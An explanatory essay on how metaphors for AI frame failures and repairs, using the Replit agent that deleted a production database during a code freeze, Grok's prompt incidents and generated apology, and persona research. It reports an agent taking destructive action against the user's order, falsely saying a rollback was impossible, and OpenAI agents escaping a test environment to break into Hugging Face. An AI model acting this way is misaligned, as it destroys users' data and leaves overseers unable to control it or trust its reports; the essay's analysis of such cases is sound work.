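# How metaphors for AI shape what counts as a failure and what counts as a repair

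## What a metaphor does when something goes wrong

A metaphor describes one thing in terms of another, and people often talk about artificial intelligence (AI) this way, calling a system a tool, a brain, an assistant, a black box or a parrot. When a system fails, they tend to treat it as a machine with a defect, a mind that made a mistake, or a brittle object that broke outside the conditions it could stand. These metaphors lead to different ideas of what caused the failure, who is responsible and what would count as a repair. A repair here means any change that would stop the failure from recurring, whether in code, training, access, working procedures or law. The concepts for studying these effects come from linguistics, policy analysis, media research and the philosophy of mind.

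### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application on Replit, where an AI agent writes programs from plain-language descriptions. After nine days the agent deleted the production database, which held the application's live data. According to SaaStr, the loss included 1,206 executive records and over 1,196 company records. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, an order to change nothing, and by SaaStr's account had repeated it eleven times in capital letters. Tom's Hardware reported that when Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent produced text admitting to a "catastrophic error in judgment" and stating that it had "panicked". The supposed trigger, according to Fortune (2025), was a set of database queries that returned no results.

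The agent also reported that a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state, was impossible. Lemkin tried one anyway, and it worked. The next day the agent broke a code freeze again, according to The Register's report, listed in the AI Incident Database as *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025).

Some background helps in reading the line about panic. According to The Stack, Replit's agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, two language models from Anthropic. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on an enormous body of writing by having it predict the next fragment of text and adjusting the numbers slightly to make the correct fragment more probable. They then train it further on example conversations and reward answers that people or automatic checks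 rate highly. This gives its output a consistent character, or persona, usually that of a helpful assistant. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a program in which such a model decides which tools to call and acts on the results. The model writes a command, the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Without those tools, Lemkin's model could have written a destructive command but not run it.

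The agent produced the "panicked" passage the same way it produced the rest of its text, in response to a user who wanted an explanation. The passage is not a measurement of what was happening inside the model. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026), which analyzes the case as an insurer might, recommends reconstructing such events from logs, database state and backups rather than from the agent's account.

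When an agent in development deleted production data, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, described the incident as one would a fault in a machine. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it "should never be possible". On this description, the cause is a missing permission barrier, since Replit used one database for both testing changes and serving live customers, and the repair is to split the database. Masad announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback and a planning-only mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. Replit's current documentation page, *Development and production databases*, states that the agent can read the production database through a copy but cannot change it. Replit did not shut down the old databases that copied apps had shared until June 8, 2026, and it still explains to customers how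 to check whether their own app has the legacy set-up.

If "panicked" is taken literally, the cause was the agent's state during the session. A barrier would limit the damage but wouldn't prevent the panic, so the repair would be a steadier model or a different way of talking to it. In *Do not yell at the language model*, a blog post from the days after the incident, Goedecke gives advice on how to talk to the model. Lemkin had demanded an apology letter from the agent. Goedecke argues that this is a really bad idea, because a model continues the conversation it is given, and a conversation full of confessed blunders pushes it towards the persona of an incompetent assistant. Goedecke recommends correcting the error briefly and moving on, or starting again. The post contains no test of this. It also denies that there is any sentient creature to scold, so the advice doesn't depend on the panic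 being real.

Someone could also say that the agent broke under unusual conditions: over 100 hours of work, a freeze in force, and empty results where there should have been data. The repair would then be to test agents in such conditions and keep them out of jobs beyond the tested range. SaaStr gives other companies similar advice, recommending these tools for prototypes and non-critical applications, and traditional development for everything the business depends on.

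Wang and colleagues have since tested the effect of the missing barrier by rebuilding the incident offline. In their version, a user reports a broken search function during a code freeze, and the test suite recreates a table in a database shared with production. An agent that runs the tests to check its fix wipes 1,206 records. A matched control differs only in that the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

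That is good evidence that a shared database is enough to produce this kind of loss, without anything like panic. It also counts somewhat against "unusual conditions", because running the tests after a fix is a routine step in programming. It can't establish what happened in Lemkin's session, because Lemkin never published the full sequence of prompts and the rebuild had to use newer models. The model still mattered. When Wang and colleagues ran the same task in two shipped coding products, Claude Code and Codex CLI, both asked for permission under the freeze and deleted nothing in three sessions each. Separating the databases also wouldn't resolve one of Lemkin's complaints, since an agent confined to a test database can still ignore an order to change nothing.

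### Source, target and what carries over

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson gave the standard account of metaphor in *Metaphors We Live By* (1980). They held that metaphor is primarily a way of thinking and only secondarily a way of decorating sentences, and defined it as "understanding and experiencing one kind of thing in terms of another". People speak of spending, saving and wasting time because they understand time through money. Nerlich (2024), in *Hunting for AI metaphors*, uses the usual terms: speakers map what they know, or think they know, about a source onto a target. With "panicked", the source is a frightened person and the target is a program that issued a destructive command. The metaphor also carries over the ideas that panic is sudden and passes, that it overrides what a person knows, and that it partly excuses them, though none of this was in the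 logs.

Mishra and Henriksen (2026) stress in *The Mirror and the Black Box* that metaphors also hide things. In their catalogue of AI metaphors, human-like ones such as "assistant" or "copilot" highlight social roles and proneness to error but obscure the lack of real intention and accountability. Mechanical ones such as "calculator for words" highlight function but obscure the capacity for surprising output. Either kind would have left out part of Lemkin's case.

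The least noticed metaphor in the story may be "code freeze", which implies that nothing will change. Programmers use the phrase without thinking of ice, and the implication is usually safe in a company where access controls enforce the freeze. It was false on Replit in July 2025, where the freeze consisted of sentences in a conversation that the agent could act on or not. SaaStr concluded that enforcing a true freeze was impossible on the platform.

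Donald Schön, who studied how professionals think, argued in a 1979 essay on what he called generative metaphor that the hard part of policy is defining the problem, and that the name people give a problem already contains much of its solution. In urban housing, for example, planners who saw a run-down district as blighted, as if it had a disease, concluded that the city should clear it and rebuild. Others who saw the same streets as a natural community wanted to protect them. Both groups could point to facts, and both found the step from facts to recommendation obvious. Schön therefore thought that people should make the metaphor explicit and ask where the comparison fails.

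The coverage of Replit shows the same step on a smaller scale. "Missing separation" is hardly a diagnosis, since it only names the repair as absent. Tom's Hardware wrote that the platform had "gone rogue" and, two sentences later, that staff were working to "rein in" the tool. Describing the tool as if it were an animal that had bolted makes reins seem the right repair, whereas describing the failure as a wrong database address in a settings file would not.

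For whole stories rather than single words, media researchers speak of frames. Robert Entman's definition of 1993 is the one they cite most. To frame something is to select some aspects of it and make them more prominent, and a frame can do four things: define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. A metaphor is one way to set a frame. Applied to the Replit case, the four functions come out like this:

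| | Machine | Mind | Brittle object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Development work could destroy live data | The agent disobeyed, then gave a false account | The agent's behaviour gave way when it mattered |
| Cause | One database for two purposes | Panic, or a mistaken belief | A situation outside the tested range |
| Judgement | Replit's design was unacceptable | The agent broke the user's trust | Someone relied on the product too far |
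| Remedy | Separate databases, restricted access | Calmer correction, better training | Wider tests, narrower use |

Entman noted that a text need not perform all four framing functions and that one sentence can perform several. Masad stated the problem and judged it in two short sentences, then set out the remedies. The Stack used a different frame, centred on the customer. Its headline was about a "vibe-coding CEO" who deleted the database. It was critical of the CEO and gave the cause as a failure to read the manual, which documented the rollback function.

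A frame can leave out a factor as large as the one it includes. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, describe similar deletions at two other companies in February and April 2026, and observe that most discussion concerns the agent and treats the database as a passive victim. They ran small language models as agents on nine database systems. With default settings, permanent loss of protected records ranged from none in 432 trials on Apache Cassandra, which takes a snapshot before it drops a table, to 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The exact spread calls for some caution, because their set-up had purged a log that might have recovered more on MySQL. Still, the spread between databases was about as wide as the spread between models, 3.0% to 16.8%, and an account that covers only the agent's conduct leaves it out. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026),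 a catalogue of 487 events, avoids choosing between agent and database by treating agent failures as failures of a system in which a model's behaviour combines with credentials, tools and delegated authority.

### Three stances and what counts as a malfunction

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. The physical stance is to work from its material make-up and the laws of physics. The design stance is to assume that it will do what it was designed to do, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at the set hour without opening it up. The intentional stance is to treat it as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and expect it to act accordingly. Dennett's favourite example was a chess computer. Tracing its currents would take far too long, so its opponent does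 best to ask what a good player would do.

Each stance allows for its own kind of malfunction. In the physical stance, a malfunction is a broken part, such as a failed disk. No account of the Replit incident mentions one, and the hardware seems to have carried out the deletion as commanded. In the design stance, a malfunction is a design error, and the shared database qualifies. An engineer chose that layout and could defend or regret it. The model is harder to assess because its reaction to an empty query came from training. No engineer wrote down how it should react, so there is no specification to compare the behaviour with.

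From the intentional stance, a failure appears as a false belief or a bad aim. The agent may have falsely believed that it was working on a disposable copy. If so, its customer, SaaStr, shared the mistake, since it admits that it never imagined that the two databases were one. SaaStr alleges a bad aim when it writes that the agent "lied" about the rollback and tried to conceal the deletion. Better information would fully repair a mistaken belief but would not stop an agent from lying. Replit chose that repair when it gave the agent access to Replit's internal documentation on backups. SaaStr classes the episode as deception, yet presumes that the documentation will fix it.

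"Panic" doesn't fit well with either Dennett's intentional stance or his design stance. The intentional stance assumes that a system is rational, and panic is a lapse of rationality. When a system stops making sense as a rational agent, Dennett advises switching to the design stance and asking how the system works.

An experimenter can change what a model believes. For each model, Wang and colleagues took the 7 to 11 rebuilt incidents it had repeated most and added a note after every tool output naming the hazard and its consequence. In the Replit case, this meant noting that the tests drop the production database. Without the note, harm occurred in 85% to 98% of sessions. With it, harm fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the four other models. Repeating the user's rule instead left harm at 67% to 80%. "It didn't know" therefore describes Sonnet's failures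 rather well, but it is a worse description for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which took the harmful step in 22 of 49 harmful sessions even though the hazard was visible to it.

Mishra and Henriksen think generative AI misleads users into taking the intentional stance, when the design stance describes the technology more accurately. Dennett would have asked which stance predicts better, because he thought that having beliefs is mostly a matter of behaving in ways that can be predicted by attributing those beliefs. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about whether "accurate" means anything more than "predictive".

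### Common, influential, misleading

Writers on this subject often conflate the claims that metaphors for AI are common, that they influence thought, and that they mislead, but each claim needs its own evidence.

Metaphors for AI are common, and counting them in texts is a research field of its own. Matthijs Maas's review for the Institute for Law & AI, *AI is Like…*, lists 55 analogies. Nerlich adds metaphors that nobody notices any more, such as "learning" and "neural network". But how often people use a metaphor reveals little about how they think. An engineer who reports that a model "learned" something may be thinking only of adjusted numbers.

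To show that a metaphor influenced people, we need to compare people who received the same facts in different words. Maas cites an experiment that did this by describing crime to some readers as a beast and to others as a virus. The Replit case doesn't include such a comparison. Masad used the language of machines and ordered a repair suited to machines, but he may well have noticed the missing barrier first and chosen the words afterwards.

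Showing that a metaphor misleads requires identifying a false conclusion that people drew because of it. Maas holds that a metaphor cannot strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That seems right about metaphors but too lenient about the inferences people draw from them, which can be false, as the one from "freeze" was. A mechanical metaphor does not automatically protect people from false conclusions either. Lemkin wrote at the time that Replit was "a tool, with flaws like every tool", but he still believed the agent's output at first when it ruled out a rollback.

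## AI as a machine: failures as defects in a product

Lemkin's remark that Replit was a tool, with flaws like every tool, is close to the oldest position on how to talk about computer failures. People who hold this machine view see an AI system as an engineered product and its failures as defects, either in the product or in the decisions of those who built and ran it. They think talk of knowing, wanting or panicking makes the defects harder to find. The view is much older than language models, and its early advocates worried less about the public than about programmers who misled themselves.

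### Bugs, errors and wishful names

In *On anthropomorphism in science*, a talk to philosophers in Texas, the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1985) described watching a microscope film of amoebae with a hundred other scientists. Grey blots drifted about until one began to divide. The halves pulled at the thread between them, and when it broke the whole room sighed with relief, as if two individuals had wanted to get free of each other.

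Dijkstra thought this habit explained nothing. If stones fall because they want to reach the centre of the earth, heavy stones should fall faster. When Galileo found that they don't, a believer could only add that heavy stones are also lazier. Dijkstra also thought the habit was harmful, because someone who accepts one human comparison loses control over which other human associations come with it, as happened with "panicked" in the Replit case.

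Dijkstra's more technical complaint was about design. He once walked out of a lecture when he heard a sentence about two computer network components begin "When this guy wants to talk to that guy". Programmers who identify with a component imagine doing its work step by step, so they check a design by imagining one run after another. They miss some because there are far too many possible runs. Dijkstra wanted them to reason about the program's text instead, as they would about a formula.

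*On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (Dijkstra, 1988) illustrates the difference with a puzzle about whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from an 8-by-8 board. Trying every arrangement would be hopeless, but colouring the board like a chessboard gives the answer. Each domino covers one black and one white square, while the missing corners have the same colour. That leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, so no arrangement can work.

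In the same lecture, Dijkstra proposed replacing the word "bug" with "error". Calling a mistake a bug makes it sound as if it crept in while the programmer wasn't looking, when in fact the programmer made it. He also liked that the new word raised people's standards, since they would consider a program with one bug almost correct but a program with an error wrong. He also suggested that departments fine people for anthropomorphic talk, at a quarter for undergraduates and five dollars for faculty.

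Dijkstra also disliked mechanical comparisons. Someone who tries a hammer on the smallest and largest nails can trust it with the sizes in between, but testing a program at its extremes offers no such assurance, because changing a single bit can have drastic consequences. He thought "software maintenance" was a silly phrase, since programs don't wear out. He also held that testing can reveal errors but never show that there are none, so the programmer's real job was to prove that the program met its specification.

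Drew McDermott had applied a similar suspicion to AI research a decade earlier. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* (1976), he attacked what he called wishful mnemonics, names that programmers give to parts of a program based on what they hope those parts will do. His best-known example is a main loop called UNDERSTAND. He advised the researcher to rename it G0034 and see whether anyone still believed it implemented some part of understanding.

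Suppose a program has a routine called UNDERSTAND that looks up each word of a sentence in a stored dictionary and returns every entry. Given "The bank raised its rates", it returns both the river bank and the lender. Its programmer might report that the program understands sentences but still struggles with ambiguous ones, and might try to improve its understanding. If the routine were renamed G0034, the program would run exactly as before, but the report would become "G0034 returns every dictionary entry for each word". The routine has no code for choosing between entries, so somebody has to write that code rather than improve an existing ability.

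McDermott's test also applies to stored data. *Truly Part of You*, an essay about his paper, describes a program that records happiness as a state of mind by linking the label HAPPINESS to the label STATE-OF-MIND. If we rename the second label G1073, the program has recorded that happiness is a G1073.

McDermott's test, by design, can't show that a routine doesn't understand. Renaming the routine only removes an argument that rested on the name, and leaves the programmer to find a better one.

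### A vocabulary without minds

In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), the linguist Emily Bender and the computing researcher Nanna Inie want everyone who writes about AI to take McDermott's advice. They quote his passage on UNDERSTAND and extend it to current terms such as "reasoning" and "chain of thought". They also object to words for mental failure, such as "ignored", which implies that the system could have paid attention. Yet most people would probably summarise Lemkin's complaint as "the agent ignored the freeze".

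Bender and Inie's main concern is accountability. A sentence such as "ChatGPT helps the students" leaves out the people who built the product and the people who chose to use it. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* likewise argues that responsibility for a failure looks vaguer when a system is said to have "decided" something than when a company is said to have configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. Experimenters have tested whether such wording affects readers in this way. Bender and Inie also blame product design, including the chat window and the use of "I". Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has similarly criticised training that makes models seem human.

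In February 2026 Inie and Bender, with P. Zukerman, published a list of replacements in the journal First Monday. An earlier paper by Inie and others, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), had started from four classes of anthropomorphic language. The new one has eight, according to the summary by Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*. For words of emotion the advice is simply to avoid them, and for human roles such as "tutor" it is to describe a tool that people use. The others come with substitutes:

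| Kind of wording | Usual | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Cognition and its products | artificial intelligence | probabilistic automation |
| | speech recognition | automatic transcription |
| | model mistakes | model errors |
| Communication | prompt, answer | text input, output |
| Agency | ChatGPT assisted students | the students used ChatGPT |
| Names and pronouns | who's right? | is the machine output correct? |
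| Biology | the model consumes data | data is used in setting model weights |

Some of the substitutes are more useful than others. "The students used ChatGPT" makes clear who did what, and "automatic transcription" describes the product's function better than "speech recognition". Bender and Inie also prefer to say what a model is "good for" rather than "good at". Downes, who writes about education and technology, finds the difference small, and he seems right in the case of a translation program.

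A few of the substitutes fall short of the list's purpose. "Data is used in setting model weights" omits who used the data. "Model errors" attributes the errors to the model, whereas Dijkstra chose the word "error" to attribute them to the programmer. A report written to hold people to account would also have to identify the company that trained the model, the data it used, and whoever approved the release.

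### Where to look for the defect

Even people who think of AI as a product can look for the defect in the wrong place. In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can say whether a model is safe without specifying where and how people will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to lure someone to a harmful web page. The email may be an ordinary reminder about a deadline. The page behind the link makes it malicious, and the model that writes the email never receives that page. The model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead put the defences in email scanners and lists of dangerous addresses.

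Narayanan and Kapoor limit the claim mostly to deliberate or casual misuse and think it holds less strongly for accidents. They also make an exception for sexual images of children, which are wrong whatever anyone does with them, so developers should train models to refuse such requests. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, and that blanket statements don't help in choosing between them. Since Narayanan and Kapoor don't call work on the model useless, the dispute is mainly about where to look first.

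Their advice would bring AI closer to ordinary safety engineering. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) explains that engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, which for a self-driving car includes road layout, speed limits and weather. Researchers studying the most advanced AI models more often ask what a model could do in general, such as evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

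For agents, much of the context consists of permissions. Britain's data protection regulator has warned that an agent may have purposes that are too wide and access to more personal data than it needs. Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, answer that an agent doesn't broaden its purpose on its own, and that if it reads data it shouldn't, a developer failed to restrict its access.

On the machine view, a failure can come from a bad specification, use in untested conditions, a missing safeguard or a management decision. Replit's shared database was a case of a missing safeguard. In 2025, Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, had failures that came from bad specification and bad management.

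In May 2025 Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed an employee's unauthorised change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. According to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations*, the company added checks to its code review, planned constant monitoring and restricted who could change the prompt. All of these repairs apply to the company's procedures rather than to the model.

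In July Grok posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". NewsNation's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* reported that xAI apologised and blamed outdated code, active for 16 hours, that had made Grok susceptible to extremist posts by users. The company removed the code, reworked the system and promised to publish the new prompt. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* identifies the fault as an old instruction that led the bot to mirror the tone of posts on X, and says that, by xAI's account, the instruction had "slipped into" the prompt. Like the bug Dijkstra described, the instruction seems to have got in by itself. Mechanical language can also spare people blame in this way, since somebody must have written the instruction and left it there.

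The engineers' repairs are access limits, redesign and testing. Incident reporting and liability are meant to give companies a reason to make these repairs. Narayanan and Kapoor want anyone who hosts a model to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. They also cite the legal principle of the least-cost avoider, under which the party that could have prevented a harm most cheaply should pay for it. They think developers should bear some of the cost of harmful uses, but the law has no way to make them. They suspect that companies like the idea of safety as a property of the model partly because it would make liability simple, with a company paying only if the model's guarantees failed.

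### The Grok apology

In January 2026 the press gave critics of anthropomorphic language an unusually clear example. On December 28, 2025, Grok generated and posted a sexualised image of two young girls at a user's request. A user then prompted it for a "heartfelt apology". The output was signed "Grok" and contained an expression of deep regret, a description of the incident as a failure in safeguards, and a statement that xAI was reviewing it.

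*Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) reports that Reuters then asked xAI for comment and received its stock reply, "legacy media lies", and that its reporters apparently took Grok's post for a fuller statement. Other outlets seem to have adapted the Reuters story. Newsweek's headline said that Grok had apologised, and a subheading in The Guardian said that xAI had promised to improve its systems. xAI had issued no such statement. Ars Technica checked the accounts of Grok, xAI, X's safety team and Musk and found no official acknowledgement (*xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids*, 2026). On January 14 Musk said only that he was not aware of any "naked underage images" from Grok (LexisNexis, *Elon Musk says unaware of Grok generating explicit images of minors*, 2026).

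The apology was no evidence of what xAI thought. *No, Grok can't really "apologize" for posting non-consensual sexual images* reports that someone else asked Grok for a "defiant non-apology" and got one that dismissed the image as "just pixels" and told critics to log off. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) recounts that other users had the apology rewritten in the voice of the Star Wars character Jar Jar Binks. Ball adds that Grok couldn't have investigated anything, so its explanation of how the image came about was uninformative too. Parker Molloy, who collected the headlines in *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient*, thinks they gave readers the impression that someone was taking responsibility.

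A stricter vocabulary might have helped prevent this. A reporter who has to write "a user generated an apology with Grok" must first find out who asked for it, and the answer undermines the story. But some reporters already knew that a user had asked for the apology. An article from The Hill, which NewsNation ran as *Musk's AI chatbot Grok apologizes after generating sexualized image of young girls*, mentions the request and still opens by stating that Grok apologised.

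The Guardian's subheading is a harder case for Bender and Inie because it named the company rather than the chatbot, as they recommend, and was still false. The mechanical words were also the ones that misled people most. Few readers would act on a chatbot's regret, but "a failure in safeguards" that xAI "is reviewing" sounds as if the company has found the fault and is fixing it.

Lawyers have made a similar mistake. In February 2026, Ball reports, the publishers Hachette and Cengage filed a complaint against Google over the books used to train its Gemini model. They stated that Gemini had "confirmed" that its information about a novel came from its training data. As these systems are usually understood, a model can't look up what its developers trained it on, so the confirmation proves nothing. The passages of the novel that Gemini reproduced are much better evidence. Joanna Bryson, a professor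 of ethics and technology, told Ball that even she has to search her drafts for every "AI" to make sure she hasn't used it as a noun.

It is fairly clear what xAI had to repair. Sexual images of children are one of Narayanan and Kapoor's exceptions, so the model should refuse to make them. Users also had Grok make sexualised images of women without their consent, and here context matters again. Narayanan and Kapoor first listed such images as another exception, then corrected themselves after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person in a picture consented. A developer can only make the model refuse all intimate images, including consensual ones, and they consider that tradeoff worthwhile.

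### When nobody wrote the faulty line

Dijkstra could speak of an error because a programmer had written the wrong line and a specification showed that it was wrong. A language model's behaviour comes from training, so an engineer who looks for the defective part may not find one. Engineers can't prove the model correct either, because nobody has written a specification of "helpful assistant" that would allow a proof.

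In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) finds it suspect when promoters of language models call the source of their systems' capabilities mysterious, and argues that the claimed capabilities are themselves extrapolations from finite tests. This is a fair warning against wishful names for capabilities, but it doesn't answer the objection. People can build a system without being able to explain it, just as they brewed beer for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast did.

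Others who hold the machine view can give a better reply by granting that no single part is defective and pointing to the decisions around the model. A company chose the training data and the behaviour to reward, decided which tests were enough, and released the product with certain permissions. On this view, the company is responsible for how the product behaves, even though it didn't design everything inside the model.

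Osmond and Jego accept a strong form of the objection. They hold that a developer can't foresee an agent's intermediate steps, and that standard testing doesn't work for such systems because it compares a fixed output with a known baseline. Yet they still want the developer's choices examined under the law. This position makes sense if the developer's duty is to limit what any step can do, which doesn't require foreseeing the steps. In the rebuilt Replit incident, the agents that had access only to a temporary database destroyed no live records, whatever steps they took.

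Limits of this kind can fail, as they did in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. They also don't prevent failures that need no special access. The Replit agent misled its user, Lemkin, about the rollback simply by writing him a message, which it was supposed to be able to do.

For Dijkstra, calling a fault an "error" established both who was to blame and where to look, since the programmer who had written the faulty line could also correct it. With a trained model, the company may be responsible for a failure while its engineers have no idea what to change. xAI could delete the instruction to match the tone of posts on X, but that doesn't explain why Grok went as far as calling itself "MechaHitler" when it followed the instruction.

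*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) offers the term "agentic tool" as a compromise. It describes a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while people remain the source of its objectives and constraints. The term lets people admit that the system acts and still hold its makers responsible. An engineer who has to work out why the system pursued a goal one way rather than another will also need some account of what went on inside it.

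## AI as a mind: failures as errors of belief, motive or character

People who hold the mind view explain a system's failures by what it believes, what it is trying to achieve and what sort of character it has. They don't need to think it feels anything. Developers train a language model on human writing and then train it further to maintain a single persona, so ordinary psychology should predict much of what the model does, including how it fails.

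### What a company wants

Goedecke (2026), the blogger who advised users not to scold the Replit agent, has since made the general case in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*. Goedecke points out that people say Amazon "wants" one thing or "is afraid of" another. This helps them make sense of what Amazon does, even though no single employee need have the feeling and nobody thinks the company has it. Like Dennett, Goedecke also uses the example of a chess program, Stockfish, whose moves are easier to explain as attempts to protect its king than as arithmetic.

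The Stockfish example supports attributing aims to an AI but not a humanlike character, since nobody expects a chess engine to get discouraged after losing its queen. To get from aims to character, Goedecke needs two further premises: that a system trained on human text will tend to act in human ways, and that developers deliberately give agents a personality. A sceptic might answer that a statistical imitator of human writing will of course act like a human. Goedecke replies that the sceptic has then accepted the view without noticing.

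Goedecke's main evidence is the break-in at Hugging Face, where OpenAI's agents divided the work, argued, and sometimes sacrificed themselves for the group. Someone who thinks of the agents as roughly human would have expected all of these behaviours, but each needs a new explanation if they are ordinary programs. This is a fair argument that the human comparison is the simpler explanation, though it is easier to see behaviour as humanlike afterwards than to predict it.

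Goedecke also denies that this way of talking excuses companies. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had hacked Hugging Face, people could blame OpenAI without first proving that interns have no minds. The argument is sound, but it doesn't fully answer Bender and Inie's complaint, which was about the impression such sentences leave on readers.

### The author and the character

Goedecke's other example is Hamlet, who isn't sentient but still wants justice. That desire belongs to the character rather than to Shakespeare. Researchers have used this distinction to work out what has the beliefs and aims that a chatbot seems to have.

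*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) compares a chatbot's character to the way it plays 20 questions. A person who plays fairly picks an object at the start and sticks to it. A chatbot answers without having picked one and keeps each answer consistent with those before it, so fewer objects fit as the game goes on. When the guesser gives up, the chatbot names one of the objects that still fit, but it could just as well have named another. On this view, many roles are likewise open to the chatbot at the start of a conversation, and fewer remain after each exchange.

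The role-play account let people use everyday words for belief and desire without thinking that a program suffers. In 2022 a Google engineer, Blake Lemoine, came to believe that the company's chatbot LaMDA was conscious, and Google fired him. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) explains that, on the role-play account, "LaMDA is in pain" is acceptable as shorthand for saying that LaMDA is in pain within a fiction. The fiction has real effects once the character has tools, since an agent that plays a careless programmer deletes real records.

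*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), by three researchers at Anthropic, develops the idea into something closer to a theory. In the first stage of training, a model learns to continue all kinds of text. One of their examples is a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue it well, a model has to track what each of them knows and wants. After enough such text, it can simulate a huge range of characters. The second stage of training refines one of them, which they call the Assistant, and users mostly deal with that character. Marks and colleagues freely attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant but are wary of attributing them to the network that produces it, much as a reader can discuss David's motives without attributing them to the story's author.

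Under the theory, training on an example should make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that response to that request. Training on statements about a character should also have an effect. In one experiment, researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the claim that an AI called Pangolin responds in German, without ever showing it a German response. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it wrote in German.

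Some of the evidence comes from patterns of activity inside the networks that appear when a model reads text in which people are flattering, secretive or sarcastic. When researchers injected one of these patterns while the model was acting as an assistant, the assistant took on the same trait. So the Assistant seems to be made from the same patterns as the other characters. Marks and colleagues admit that patterns left over from the first stage may be easier to find, which would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

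This version of the mind view gives developers reasons to doubt what a model says, though the mind view has a reputation for credulity. When researchers started a response for Claude Opus 4 with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued by describing a goal of making paperclips. Later training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in paperclips, but they are the stock example in stories about AI takeover, so the model had supplied a plausible secret for an AI character.

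The "panicked" message on Replit may have a similar explanation, since a person who had just wiped a database might well write that. But when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro expressed panic while playing Pokémon, its reasoning and decisions tended to be worse. A model that writes like a panicked person may therefore also act like one. Panicky text logged before the deletion would have been much better evidence that Lemkin's agent did this than the message it wrote afterward.

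### Flattery, lies and the repair of character

Flattery is hard to describe as a defect, because no component has broken and the user may have liked the answer. It is recognizable as a failure only across many answers, which show a system that tends to tell people what they would like to hear. That tendency is a trait of character. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* treats both flattery and the invention of facts as shifts in such traits, which researchers can trace to patterns of activity in the network. Training data, a system prompt or a few examples can strengthen or weaken these patterns, so a developer can look for the source of a shift.

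Anthropic puts Grok's "MechaHitler" episode under the same heading, which suggests an answer to the question xAI's repair left open. An instruction to match the tone of extremist posts may have made an entire extremist character more probable, including details that no instruction mentioned, such as a name. This is a guess about Grok, but it has some support from models that became hostile in unrelated conversations after researchers trained them only to write insecure code.

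On this view, a model can also fail in ways that a product test would miss. Suppose a company wants its model to keep the system prompt secret. It could train the model to say that it doesn't know of any system prompt, or that it can't share it. Neither reply reveals the prompt, so a test that only checked for leaks would give no reason to prefer either. But Marks and colleagues predict that training the model to give the untruthful reply would make the Assistant more willing to lie elsewhere, because it is the kind of thing a liar would write.

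A developer therefore has to consider what each rule teaches the model about its own character, which is a large part of the case for giving reasons instead of bare rules. In 2023, Anthropic's "constitution" for its model Claude was a fairly short set of principles from sources such as the UN Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. The January 2026 version runs to 79 pages, according to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, and explains the reasons for its instructions. One of its examples is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns emotional. Claude might follow this rule correctly and still develop a worse character, because following it even when it didn't help the person could teach Claude that it is the kind of entity that cares more about covering itself than about helping people.

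*The AI Welfare Movement's Uncertainty Principle* quotes passages of the constitution that ask Claude to treat its values as its own and to hold them without pressure or fear. Marks and colleagues see the document partly as an attempt to create a new type of character. Few fictional AIs are comfortable with being switched off, so a model that draws on fiction has few examples of that attitude to follow. Marks and colleagues also suggest adding stories about well-behaved AIs to the training text, which appears to help.

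OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, likewise gives reasons alongside its firm rules. A company can explain its rules to a model without saying anything about what kind of being the model is.

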